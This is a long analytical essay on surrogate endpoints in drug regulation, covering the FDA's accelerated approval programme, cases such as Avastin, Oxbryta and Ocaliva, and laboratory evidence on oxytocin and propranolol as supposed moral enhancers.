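Drug regulation relies heavily on surrogates. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that 49% of the main trials supporting drug uses newly approved in the United States between 2002 and 2012 had a surrogate as their primary endpoint.

Few of these measures have strong evidence behind them. In a 2024 review in *JAMA*, Wallach and colleagues found no published meta-analysis for 22 of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. The surrogates came from the FDA's list, according to Emory University. Joseph Ross, a co-author, told RAPS that some surrogates are strong, such as forced-breath lung capacity in chronic lung disease and protein in the urine in certain kidney diseases. He also asked regulators to publish any better evidence they hold. Outsiders can't check a surrogate without a published meta-analysis,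 though it may still be a good one.

Surrogates have a worse record in cancer. *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival.

Experts can also disagree about the same measure. In 2012 Fleming and Powers sorted endpoints into true outcomes, validated surrogates, surrogates reasonably likely to predict benefit, and mere correlates. They classed lung capacity as a mere correlate in lung disease. They put HIV viral load only in the "reasonably likely" group, and only for large, lasting effects in some settings, although the FDA had been granting full approval based on it for years. Some of the disagreement reflects their stricter standard of proof, and some may reflect later evidence.

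Trials with surrogate endpoints also report larger effects. *Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes*, a preliminary analysis, collected 138 trials with a surrogate as the main outcome and 132 with an outcome that mattered directly to patients, from six leading journals in 2005 and 2006. In the full analysis, published in the *BMJ* in 2013, Ciani and colleagues found that effects in the surrogate trials were about 47% larger, measured by the ratio of odds ratios (1.47, interval 1.07 to 2.01). This difference could arise even in well-run trials, because a drug usually changes a measurement close to its point of action more than it changes survival. The surrogate trials were also smaller, and smaller trials tend to have larger published effects. But a reader who takes a large effect on a surrogate as a sign of a large benefit to patients will often overestimate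 the benefit.

### Estimating the risk of a reversal

Recent methods try to estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. Hsiao, Tian and Parast use one earlier trial that measured both endpoints to estimate a curve relating the surrogate to the outcome in each arm. They then generate hundreds of curves that differ somewhat from these. For each pair of curves, they use the surrogate values from the new trial to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome. The estimated risk of the paradox is the share of pairs for which the treatment does harm. They call this share the "resilience probability", which is confusing because a low value is good.

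The analysts tried this with the 1997 indinavir trial as the earlier study and another comparison of two-drug and three-drug HIV treatment as the new one. CD4 count served as the surrogate and viral load as the outcome. The estimated risk of a reversal was 1.4%, with a standard error of the same size. This estimate depends on a limit, set by hand, on how far the new curves may deviate from the old ones. When the analysts allowed much larger deviations, they could no longer call the risk low. One earlier trial can't show what limit is reasonable, and a new drug with an unknown off-target effect could produce a deviation beyond any limit that seemed generous beforehand.

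Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate the allowance from several earlier trials. In simulations with ten earlier trials, estimates from their flexible curves were usually close to the true risk. Estimates from straight lines could be badly wrong, and in one setting they put the risk at 84% when it was 8%.

Hsiao and Parast's application to real patients is much less convincing. They took data from a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs and treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate trial. Among one psychiatrist's patients, the experimental drug did better than the comparison drug on the surrogate but worse on the main symptom scale, and the method estimated a 15% risk of a reversal. Among another's, the experimental drug did better on both, and the estimate was 2%. The standard errors were 35 and 31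 percentage points, too large to distinguish the two estimates, though Hsiao and Parast take the result as support for the method.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, propose a more cautious test. No patient takes both the drug and the placebo, so no trial can show how the drug changes both the surrogate and the outcome in any one person. Other methods fill this gap with an assumption. Liu and colleagues consider a range of possibilities consistent with the data and score the surrogate by the worst of them. The score shrinks towards zero when, given the data, the surrogate and the outcome could still be moving in opposite directions. Even a good surrogate may therefore get a low score. So far they have tested the method on an easy case, using the change in kidney function after 18 months to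 predict the change in the same measurement after two years.

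## Accelerated approval: the United States rules for drugs judged by a surrogate

Statisticians can rarely prove in advance that a surrogate will predict how a new drug affects patients, but regulators still have to decide whether to approve the drug. Since 1992 the United States has used a compromise called accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug because it improves a plausible but unproven surrogate. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

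### A rule made during the AIDS epidemic

In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. The review took 107 days, then a record for the agency, according to WNYC's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track*. AZT prolonged some patients' lives, but there was no alternative for those it didn't help. Activists argued that the FDA's usual process was too slow for people with a fatal disease, and in October 1988 about a thousand of them besieged the agency's headquarters.

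*Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes the FDA's concessions: formal ways for patients to take experimental drugs outside trials in 1987, faster approval for some drugs for conditions such as AIDS in 1988, and a "parallel track" for patients who could not join a trial in 1990. None of these settled how much a company had to prove. Robert Temple, an FDA official, had been distinguishing surrogates good enough for full approval from those only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The Institute for Progress credits this distinction as the basis of the 1992 rule.

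To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Trials must show that it improves a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit to patients. The company must carry out a confirmatory trial, and until that trial succeeds the label must state that clinical benefit is not yet established, as *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* explains. The FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company neglects it.

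Under the "reasonably likely" rule, a company still has to prove, to the usual standard, that its drug changes the surrogate, but it can wait until later to prove that this change helps patients.

### Ordinary approval and the list of accepted surrogates

The FDA requires a surrogate used for ordinary approval to be "known to predict" benefit, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. A company whose drug lowers blood pressure can therefore win permanent approval without showing that it prevents strokes. HIV viral load later met this standard too.

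A law passed in 2016 required the FDA to publish the surrogates it accepts. The resulting table, which the agency has updated since 2018, has more than 200 entries. Each entry lists the disease, the patients, the surrogate, the type of drug and the kind of approval the surrogate can support. FAS points out that the table doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each surrogate, and that companies still use it as a guide when they design trials.

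The FDA accepts a surrogate for a stated context of use, meaning a particular disease, group of patients and purpose. A measure that is acceptable in one context can be misleading in another. The Institute for Progress calls progression-free survival highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but nearly worthless in breast cancer. The colorectal claim is generous, since Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.57.

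Companies and researchers can also ask the FDA to qualify a surrogate, which lets anyone use it in the stated context. This requires a meta-analysis of randomised trials that shows a trial-level association. In December 2025, the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013 and used data from completed trials. Only four other surrogates were then in the process. The Institute for Progress complains that the FDA demands the most evidence for new surrogates and rarely re-examines old ones.

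Even bone density is not a reliable surrogate for every drug. Sodium fluoride raised it, but women who took the drug broke more bones. Evidence from familiar osteoporosis drugs therefore would not show that bone density predicts fractures for a new drug that changes how bone is built.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. It was already on sale for colon and lung cancer when its maker, Genentech, applied to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. The main evidence was the E2100 trial, in which 722 patients received the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median survival was 26.7 months with it and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

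An advisory committee voted five to four against approval in December 2007. The FDA went ahead anyway and granted accelerated approval in February 2008. By then two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, had finished enrolling patients, and both reported results by mid-2009:

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Median progression-free survival without bevacizumab | With bevacizumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.9 months | 11.8 months |
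| AVADO (higher dose) | Docetaxel | 8.2 months | 10.1 months |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 5.7 months | 8.6 months |
| RIBBON-1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 8.0 months | 9.2 months |

Neither new trial showed that patients lived longer. The hazard ratio for death was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08) in a later analysis that pooled the 2,447 patients from all three trials. Bevacizumab also caused high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut, some of them fatal.

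Bevacizumab's effect on the surrogate shrank from six months to between one and three, although the case is often described as one where the surrogate improved and survival did not. Genentech argued that the drug worked especially well with paclitaxel, the combination tested in E2100. But MERiDiAN, a later trial of the same combination, found a gain of only about two months, so E2100 had probably overstated the effect.

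In July 2010 the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from the label, and in December the FDA proposed removing it. Genentech demanded a public hearing. At the hearing the following June, patients pleaded to keep the drug. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval in November 2011. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. European regulators had the same trials but kept it approved for breast cancer in combination with paclitaxel.

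The confirmatory evidence arrived quickly because the trials had started before the approval. The FDA was slower to act on it, revoking the approval 16 months after the committee's vote.

### Voxelotor and obeticholic acid

Bevacizumab lost its approval mainly because its benefits were too small to justify its side effects. In two recent cases involving other drugs, treated patients died or needed liver transplants more often, though the numbers were small.

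Voxelotor, sold as Oxbryta, treats sickle cell disease, in which abnormal haemoglobin clumps together and deforms red blood cells. The surrogate was the haemoglobin level, which had already misled doctors who used epoetin. In a trial of 274 patients, haemoglobin rose by more than 1 g/dL in 51% of those on the higher dose and 7% of those on placebo, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in November 2019. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly, so some haematologists had warned that the extra haemoglobin might deliver little extra oxygen.

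Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024 because patients taking it had more deaths and more of the painful crises caused by blocked blood vessels. In a trial of 236 children at high risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. Some of the deaths were from infections such as malaria, and it isn't clear how the drug contributed. The trial was meant to confirm the drug's benefit, but its main endpoint was another surrogate, the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, and the deaths came to light only because investigators also recorded harms.

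Obeticholic acid, sold as Ocaliva, treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2016 because the drug lowered alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme whose level in the blood rises when bile ducts are damaged. In the confirmatory trial of 334 patients, 28.6% of those on the drug and 28.9% of those on placebo died, had a liver transplant or showed signs of liver failure.

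The company argued that the trial was no longer fair because patients on placebo had left to take the drug, which any doctor could prescribe. It offered comparisons with patients outside the trial instead. Its complaint was reasonable, since early approval can undermine the trial that is supposed to justify it. But comparisons without randomisation can't easily replace the trial, and an advisory committee voted 13 to 1 in September 2024 that the company had not shown a benefit. The FDA then looked at trial patients whose liver disease was mild enough to qualify for the drug under its current label. Seven of 81 on the drug needed a transplant, compared with one of 68 on placebo. The company withdrew the drug in September 2025 at the FDA's request, nine years after approval.

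The FDA continued to rely on the surrogate in 2024, when it granted accelerated approval to two other drugs for the same disease because they lowered alkaline phosphatase. These drugs work differently from obeticholic acid, so its failure does not show that they will fail, but it is a good reason to wait for their confirmatory trials.

### How often patients turned out to benefit

HIV drugs had an excellent early record under accelerated approval. *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* reports that all 30 HIV treatments approved this way met their post-approval obligations. The follow-up trials were already under way when the FDA approved the drugs, according to a broadcast carried by KBIA (2022).

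Cancer drugs later came to make up most of the programme's approvals. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* reports that 16 of the 40 approvals granted in the first decade were for HIV and 12 were for cancer. In 2020, 28 of 30 were for cancer.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff) examined 46 cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of them. The FDA had nonetheless converted 63% to regular approval (Fortune, 2024), because it sometimes accepted weaker evidence.

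BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* accused the study of falsely implying that about half of these drugs are useless. The objection is partly right. A trial may miss a survival gain because it was too small, or because patients on the comparison treatment switched to the new drug when their cancer grew. Delaying a tumour's growth can also spare a patient symptoms that a questionnaire misses. But the rule requires companies to show a benefit, and after five years they had not done so for most of these drugs.

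*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) looked at 90 cancer approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024 the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 had been withdrawn and 23 were still waiting. Trials had shown a survival gain for 27 of the 90 (30%) and no gain for another 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 33, some of which had been tested only in single-arm trials, where every patient takes the drug and there is no comparison group.

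Of the 51 conversions, 26 again rested on surrogates. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* describes a 2025 *JAMA* study that found the same problem in diseases other than cancer. The study's lead author told RAPS that the FDA can't require further trials of clinical benefit after conversion, and that companies have little reason to risk a negative result. Trials may therefore never show whether a drug converted on a surrogate benefits patients.

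### Confirmatory trials that finish late

More than half of confirmatory trials missed the completion date agreed with the FDA, according to a study reported by RAPS. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had an incomplete confirmatory trial. About a third of the 104 had a trial past its planned completion date, and Medical Economics reported that four companies were more than five years late. WNYC reports that 42% of the confirmatory trials outstanding in 2022 had started more than a year after approval or had not started.

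Some delays are unavoidable, for instance when a better treatment makes the planned comparison unethical. But a company already selling a drug gains little from finishing a trial that could end its sales. Doctors also stop noticing that the evidence is provisional. Rachel Sherman, a former senior FDA official, told KBIA that they eventually think of the drug as "just another approved drug".

A long delay is also a bad sign about the drug itself. Research described in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial cancer drugs.

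Meanwhile, patients take drugs that will later fail. For four cancer uses later withdrawn, companies first made negative results public between 12 and 113 months after approval. Another study, reported in RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal*, found a median of 46 months between approval and withdrawal for a group of immune therapies. During those months, drugs that later lost approval made up about a quarter of the treatments that patients in the study started for the relevant cancers.

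### Surrogates on the ordinary route

In recent years, most cancer drug approvals based on a surrogate were regular approvals, which carry no duty to confirm that patients benefit. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports this finding from a study published in *JAMA* in July 2026. Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults between 2006 and 2025 and found that only a little over a quarter were accelerated.

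An earlier review, cited in *Informed decision-making*, similarly found that 46% of 194 cancer approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019 were accelerated.

The surrogates themselves have also become weaker:

| Share of cancer approvals | 2006 to 2010 | 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint: survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint: progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint: share of patients whose tumours shrank | 10% | 42.6% |
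| Based on a single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Shkabari and colleagues argue that early regular approval removes a safety net. How much this matters depends on the trial. A large randomised trial that finds a long delay in tumour growth and reports deaths in both arms leaves less doubt than a single-arm trial that counts shrunken tumours. Either kind of trial can lead to regular approval. Stricter rules for accelerated approval could worsen the problem if they give companies more reason to seek regular approval on the same evidence.

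### Overdue safety studies

The FDA can also require companies to study a drug's safety after approval. These studies are separate from confirmatory trials and can be required for drugs approved by any route, including drugs already shown to benefit patients.

Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that a KFF Health News analysis of FDA data found hundreds of post-approval studies of drugs and medical devices behind schedule. The total includes studies of both safety and effectiveness, so it is not a count of missing confirmatory trials.

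The main example, Tavneos, concerns safety. The FDA approved it in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of the agency's experts objected that the safety data were limited. The FDA ordered a safety study of 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage. Hilzenrath reports that the company had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug, and in April 2026 it published a proposal to withdraw the approval.

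A study in *JAMA Network Open* found that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-approval trials of safety or effectiveness for 59 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). This finding is more favorable, but both findings can be true, since the hundreds of late studies could be a modest share of a much larger total, and the 88 trials include no devices. Companies were less likely to publish completed safety trials (75%) than completed effectiveness trials (94%).

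### The 2022 reform and what the FDA did with it

In December 2022 Congress changed the rules in a large spending law. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can punish them for failing to pursue it diligently. The law also replaced formal hearings, like the one Genentech had demanded, with a shorter procedure in which the company can meet the commissioner, appeal in writing and ask for an advisory committee.

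The FDA soon used both powers. In February 2024 it withdrew its approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, about seven months after notifying the company. Pepaxto had received accelerated approval three years earlier because it shrank tumours, but in its confirmatory trial, patients taking it appeared to die sooner than patients on an existing treatment. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve odronextamab for two kinds of lymphoma. Its maker, Regeneron, said the only obstacle was that the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients.

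Draft guidance that the FDA issued in December 2024 and January 2025 explains when a confirmatory trial counts as "under way". Among other things, the agency generally expects the company to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date. Parikh, Kurian and colleagues (2025) asked for faster withdrawals and better-designed confirmatory trials in *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, a response to the December draft.

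The agency's record since then is mixed. Besides requesting the withdrawal of obeticholic acid, it restricted Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The FDA had approved Elevidys in 2023 because it made muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin, the protein these patients lack. In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. In July the agency asked the manufacturer to stop all shipments, then allowed them to resume for patients who could still walk. In November it limited the label to those patients.

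But in September 2025 the FDA also granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a very rare and often fatal disease, four months after refusing the drug ordinary approval. The evidence was an improvement in leg strength in a handful of patients. A larger randomised trial would be very hard to run because so few people have the disease.

The FDA also still uses progression-free survival to judge breast cancer drugs. In September 2026 it granted accelerated approval to camizestrant, taken with another type of cancer drug, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer* (2026). Patients switch to camizestrant when a blood test finds a particular mutation, before scans show that the cancer has grown. In the drug's main trial, switching extended median progression-free survival from about 9 to 16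 months. It has not yet been shown whether patients who switch early live longer than those who wait.

### What early access is worth

If a drug works, patients die while the regulator waits for proof. Naci and colleagues tried to measure this loss of life in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They estimated that about 179,000 people received cancer drugs early through accelerated approval, and that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life between 2012 and 2022, an average of about five months each, that they would have lost if the FDA had waited for confirmatory trials.

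The gains were uneven. Three uses of immune therapies, alone or in combination, accounted for 68% of the years gained. Nearly half of the 90 approvals produced no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That cost ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

The estimate of the benefit could be too low because it excludes younger patients and any years gained after 2022, and usually assumes no benefit where nobody had measured survival. It could also be too high because it assumes that older patients in ordinary care did as well as patients in trials, and counts a survival benefit when insurance claims did not show which use a drug was for.

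Defenders of the programme can fairly reply that a few large successes may justify many failures, because nobody can tell in advance which drugs will succeed. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval. Earlier approval also gives companies more reason to work on diseases that progress slowly.

This argument is strongest when the failures do little harm and the FDA removes them quickly. By 2020, a quarter of Medicare patients taking these drugs early were taking them for uses that later lost approval. Some of those patients had other treatments available and may have given them up.

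Regulators can also reuse a weak surrogate to approve later drugs. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it slightly increased dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and an advisory committee had opposed the decision. FAS reports that the FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, with no completed trial to confirm that any of them helped. In November 2025 the confirmatory trial of two of those drugs missed its main endpoint.

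In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. The agency's statisticians had found no association between the amyloid reduction and patients' symptoms in the drug's main trials. Three members of the advisory committee resigned. Medicare restricted coverage of the drug, which cost $56,000 a year, and the manufacturer later withdrew it.

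Two years later, a similar drug, lecanemab, passed its confirmatory trial. After 18 months, patients taking it had declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than patients on placebo. Removing amyloid may therefore help a little, but the FDA did not have good evidence of that when it approved aducanumab.

Patients don't always favour speed. *Study: Patients favor accelerated approval for oncology drugs without alternatives* (Craven, 2026) describes a small study of people with breast cancer. Most participants preferred drugs known to prolong life and preserve its quality, and said they would wait for them. They were most willing to accept uncertain evidence when no other treatment existed.

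## Oxytocin and propranolol: drugs judged by laboratory moral scores

The FDA keeps a table of the surrogates it accepts for physical diseases, but researchers who study how drugs affect moral behaviour have no equivalent and rely on laboratory moral scores, such as results on economic games and implicit tests. The hormone oxytocin and the blood pressure drug propranolol gained reputations as possible moral enhancers because they appeared to improve such scores. Other candidates include MDMA and drugs that act on serotonin.

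### The trust game

Oxytocin helps bring on labour and releases milk during breastfeeding. It also affects social behaviour in animals. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, describe experiments in which researchers injected the hormone into the brains of female rats, which then mothered orphaned pups. Such results led economists and psychologists to test whether oxytocin would make people more trusting, and most of them used the trust game.

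In the usual version of the trust game, two strangers each start with 12 units of money. One of them, the investor, sends 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The trustee then returns as much or as little as he likes, and the game ends.

If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee holds 48. He can return 24, which leaves both players with twice what they started with, or keep all 48 and leave the investor with none. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so a selfish trustee has no reason to return anything, and an investor who expects this should send nothing. In practice, many investors send money and trustees typically return some of it. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

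### The 2005 experiment

For *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues recruited 194 healthy male students in Zurich. Each man took a nasal spray containing either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo, and neither he nor the experimenters knew which. Fifty minutes later, 128 of the men played the trust game. Each made four decisions, with a different partner each time. Each monetary unit in the game was worth 0.40 Swiss francs.

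Of the 29 investors on oxytocin included in the analysis, 13 (45%) showed the maximum level of trust, compared with 6 of 29 (21%) on placebo. The average transfer was 9.6 units on oxytocin and 8.1 on placebo, a difference worth about 0.60 francs per decision. The reported p-value of 0.029 came from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

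The other men played a version without a trustee, in which a random mechanism copied the returns that real trustees had made. In this version, investors sent 7.5 units on average whether they had taken oxytocin or placebo. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin makes people more willing to take risks with other people, but not more willing to take risks in general. Their averages are too imprecise to establish this. The effect of oxytocin was 1.5 units larger in the trust game than in the random version, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.8 to 3.8.

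Even at face value, the result was a strange basis for calling oxytocin a moral drug. The trustee is the player who can behave badly, and trustees on oxytocin returned no more than trustees on placebo. Investors on oxytocin sent more without expecting more back. Sending all 12 units instead of 4 or 8 slightly reduced investors' earnings and raised their risk of a very low return. Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people could exploit others by making them more trusting.

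Oxytocin became famous despite these limits. Popular writers called it the "moral molecule", online shops sold sprays that supposedly increased trust, and some philosophers and scientists proposed using it in couples therapy.

### Attempts to repeat the result

By 2015 researchers had published six further studies of nasal oxytocin and the trust game. The first, which scanned the brains of 49 men as they played, found almost no effect of oxytocin at the start (7.75 units against 7.64). After the experimenters told the men that half of their partners had betrayed them, investors on placebo became more cautious and those on oxytocin did not. A later study of 40 men failed to reproduce this. In another study, oxytocin had its largest effect when people played against a computer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it acts only on trust in other people. In a fourth, oxytocin made women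 less trusting.

Nave and colleagues combined all seven studies, with 481 participants, and estimated that oxytocin raised transfers by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.12 to 0.28). The 2005 experiment alone gave an estimate of 0.51, the highest of the seven. The combined analysis also favored oxytocin, since it left out two conditions in which the drug seemed least likely to work and did not correct for unpublished failures.

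A different experiment shows how such a literature can go wrong. Volunteers answered intimate questions about their sex lives and put the answers in an envelope, which they could seal and tape. Only 7% of those on oxytocin did both, compared with 80% of those on placebo. But the experimenter knew who had received oxytocin and could have influenced the volunteers without meaning to. When the same laboratory ran the experiment twice more with an experimenter who didn't know, oxytocin made no difference.

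It is also unclear how much oxytocin a nasal spray delivers to the brain. When Nave and colleagues reviewed the evidence, only one study had found a rise in oxytocin in the fluid around the human brain and spinal cord after a spray. Three people received the spray in that study, and the rise appeared after 75 minutes, later than most experiments begin.

A much larger replication followed in 2020, and Ernst Fehr, one of the scientists behind the 2005 experiment, helped to run it. Declerck, Boone and colleagues report in *Oxytocin and Trust* that they registered their hypothesis in advance and then tested the same dose in a study of 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men first sat around a table in groups of eight, because the men in Zurich had also spent a few minutes together before playing. The rest stayed in private cubicles and never met.

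Contrary to the main prediction, oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. The replication was not exact, since these men knew they would play against someone from their own table, while the Zurich students knew they would not. In the cubicles, oxytocin appeared to increase trust only among men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. Declerck and colleagues had not predicted this and advised caution.

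Two later studies reached different conclusions. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues tested 211 people and combined the results with those of 321 participants from the 2020 study. They found no increase in trust from oxytocin. In the combined data, any effect was too small to interest most laboratories, and it did not depend on how trusting people were initially.

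Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, instead recruited only distrustful men and had all 359 play anonymously. Those given oxytocin sent about 15% more than those given placebo. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026, and the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* presents it as robust evidence of a selective effect. Adding 219 distrustful men from an earlier sample raised the figure to 17%, but the idea of a selective effect came from an earlier investigation, so the new men alone provide the fairer test.

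These results can both be correct, because a benefit limited to distrustful men playing anonymously could disappear in a broader group. But Vogt and colleagues tested no trusting men, and among the men they tested, the effect was no stronger in the most distrustful. The most reasonable conclusion for now is that one dose makes some distrustful men give more money to an anonymous stranger and has little or no effect on people in general.

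Oxytocin's effect on generosity may also depend on who takes it. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which oxytocin increased donations among people who had experienced more childhood adversity. A drug with opposite effects in different people could leave the average score unchanged, or improve it while making some people less generous.

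### Kinder to some people, worse to others

Larger trials can settle whether oxytocin raises scores in the trust game, but they can't show whether a higher score is good for everyone a person deals with, because the game includes only one other player.

In experiments published in 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men either oxytocin or a placebo. The men who took oxytocin favoured their own group more strongly. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others, they were more willing to sacrifice a man with a German or Arab name than a man with a Dutch one. Oxytocin mostly increased favour towards the Dutch, and the evidence that it increased hostility to outsiders was weaker. Other experiments have linked oxytocin to envy and gloating.

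This evidence deserves the same caution as the evidence on trust. Nave and colleagues cite a review in which only half of the published oxytocin studies found an overall effect on the behaviour they targeted. When researchers can examine so many groups and situations, some differences will appear by chance. Harm to outsiders is a plausible risk of oxytocin, but the existing experiments don't establish it.

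The risk would also apply to other drugs that promote cooperation. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could increase conflict between groups by also making them more partial to their own side. That would defeat Persson and Savulescu's purpose of reducing global threats such as nuclear war. Fabiano still supports moral enhancement, provided researchers work within a framework that guards against such effects.

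A trial could miss this. Suppose a drug makes people give one unit more to members of their own group and one unit less to everyone else. In a trial where students at one university play against each other, giving rises by one unit. If those students then live in a city where two-thirds of the people they deal with are outsiders, the drug reduces their giving by a third of a unit on average.

Drug trials normally record harms to the people who take the drug, so a safety board would probably miss this harm, which falls on people outside the trial. Chemists might not be able to design a version without it if the same feeling of loyalty produced both the kindness and the hostility. Encainide and flecainide may have had a similar problem, since the same action probably suppressed extra heartbeats and caused the harm.

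### Propranolol and the implicit association test

Propranolol is a beta blocker, a class of heart drugs that did prolong life after heart attacks. It blocks receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical that helps prepare the body to fight or flee. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and stage fright.

Propranolol's reputation as a moral drug comes mainly from the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words. A computer shows these one at a time, and the participant presses a left or right key. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share a key, and black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the faces swap keys, so that black faces go with pleasant words. A participant who sorts more slowly in this second arrangement is scored as biased in favour of white people. Participants don't have to state an opinion, so researchers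 hope the test detects associations that people hide or don't notice.

In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, published a randomised experiment with 36 healthy white volunteers. Each received either a single 40 mg dose of propranolol or a placebo, without knowing which, and took a test of implicit racial bias one to two hours later. On average, the placebo group showed the usual bias and the propranolol group showed none. The drug did not change volunteers' answers to direct questions about their racial attitudes.

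Some commentators took this as evidence that propranolol, a common pill, could make people less racist. Terbeck and Francis (2018) reject that reading in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement*. They write that the experiments were meant to reveal how the brain works and that the researchers had not been thinking about moral enhancement. The drug lowered the group's average score but did not lower every volunteer's. A single dose also provides little evidence about long-term use, during which propranolol's calming effect on aggression might fade while its effect on heart rate persists.

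The experiment's small size is another reason for doubt. With 18 people in each group, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the drug moved scores by nearly a full standard deviation. Psychologists' best methods for changing implicit scores typically shift them by less than a third as much. Propranolol may be far more powerful, but small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. Scores also partly reflect how well people switch between tasks and control impulses, so the drug could have changed how people performed the task rather than what they associated with each race.

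### A moral score with no agreed direction

Terbeck's group also gave volunteers propranolol or a placebo and asked them to judge 20 moral dilemmas. In some, saving several people required harming someone directly, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley. The propranolol group judged such acts less acceptable than the placebo group did. The groups' judgements did not differ for dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person.

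Whether this was an improvement depends on the moral theory. Someone who thinks killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences would say propranolol improved moral judgement. A utilitarian, who wants the outcome with the fewest deaths, would say the drug made it worse.

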